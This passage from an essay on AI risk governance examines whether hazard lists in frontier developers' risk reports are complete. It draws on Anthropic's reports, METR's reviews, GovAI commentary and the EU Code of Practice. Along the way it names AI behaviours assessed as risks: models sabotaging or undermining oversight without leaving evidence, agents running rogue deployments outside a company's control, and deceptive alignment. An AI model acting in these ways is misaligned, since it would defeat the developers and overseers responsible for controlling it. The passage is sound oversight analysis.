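Like u in the pump's risk budget, the middle term lets readers see that the list might be incomplete and ask how large the term is. Anthropic argues that the term is low, mainly on the grounds that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these are the pathways it could identify. This is weak evidence, because a careful team that had missed a pathway would say the same. Anthropic also rates the term in words, not numbers, which makes it hard to say how bad an omitted pathway would have to be to change the conclusion.

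Many of the report's other arguments depend on one general claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, the absence of observed sabotage is informative about many pathways at once, perhaps including unlisted ones, but if it is false, several ratings become too optimistic together. DeepMind's case has the same trade-off, though Anthropic's argument doesn't rest entirely on the general claim.

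A completeness argument for the hazard list would not have caught every problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and the disclosure made its previous rating look too favourable. The hazard was on the list, as the hot duct was for the Nimrod, but the control failed.

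Outside reviewers have found both kinds of problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) addressed the claim that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and reviewed two successive versions of it, which is much better access than the reviewers of DeepMind's case had.

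The clearest example of a missing risk comes from METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research and development. Anthropic assessed the danger that AI might fully automate AI research. METR objected that AI could contribute to the same threat by greatly accelerating the research before fully automating it. Checking only whether Anthropic had supported its claims would not have revealed this pathway, because the claims didn't cover it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.

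Anthropic's planned changes addressed the survey mistake but not the missing pathway. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes those changes into account and raises no further objection to how Anthropic presents the evidence, but it repeats the objection about acceleration. Adding a pathway takes more work than correcting a miscounted answer, because it needs its own argument and evidence, and it might change the conclusion. METR also notes that the claims apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they don't cover Mythos Preview.

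Reviewers who start from a developer's report may still adopt the developer's view of what matters. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also made its own assessment of the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Applying one outside threat model to four companies could reveal a danger that one of them left out. It could also miss the same danger at all four, since METR chose the threat.

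Outside review is not routine yet. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help govern the company, may request an external review of a Risk Report, but the blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August one.

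### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to search for others. Developers who sign must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks the model could pose to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of these are systemic. They then develop scenarios for the risks they identify and describe the process in a report to the EU's AI Office.

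The fixed list prevents a developer from quietly dropping a hazard that is hard to argue about. Feakins and colleagues' example covers CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment, one route to loss of control. It does not cover cyberattacks or manipulation, so a developer who copied it would still have to add them. The duty to search addresses external completeness in principle. But a developer can describe its search honestly without showing that it found enough hazards, and the AI Office would still have to judge what the developer might have missed.
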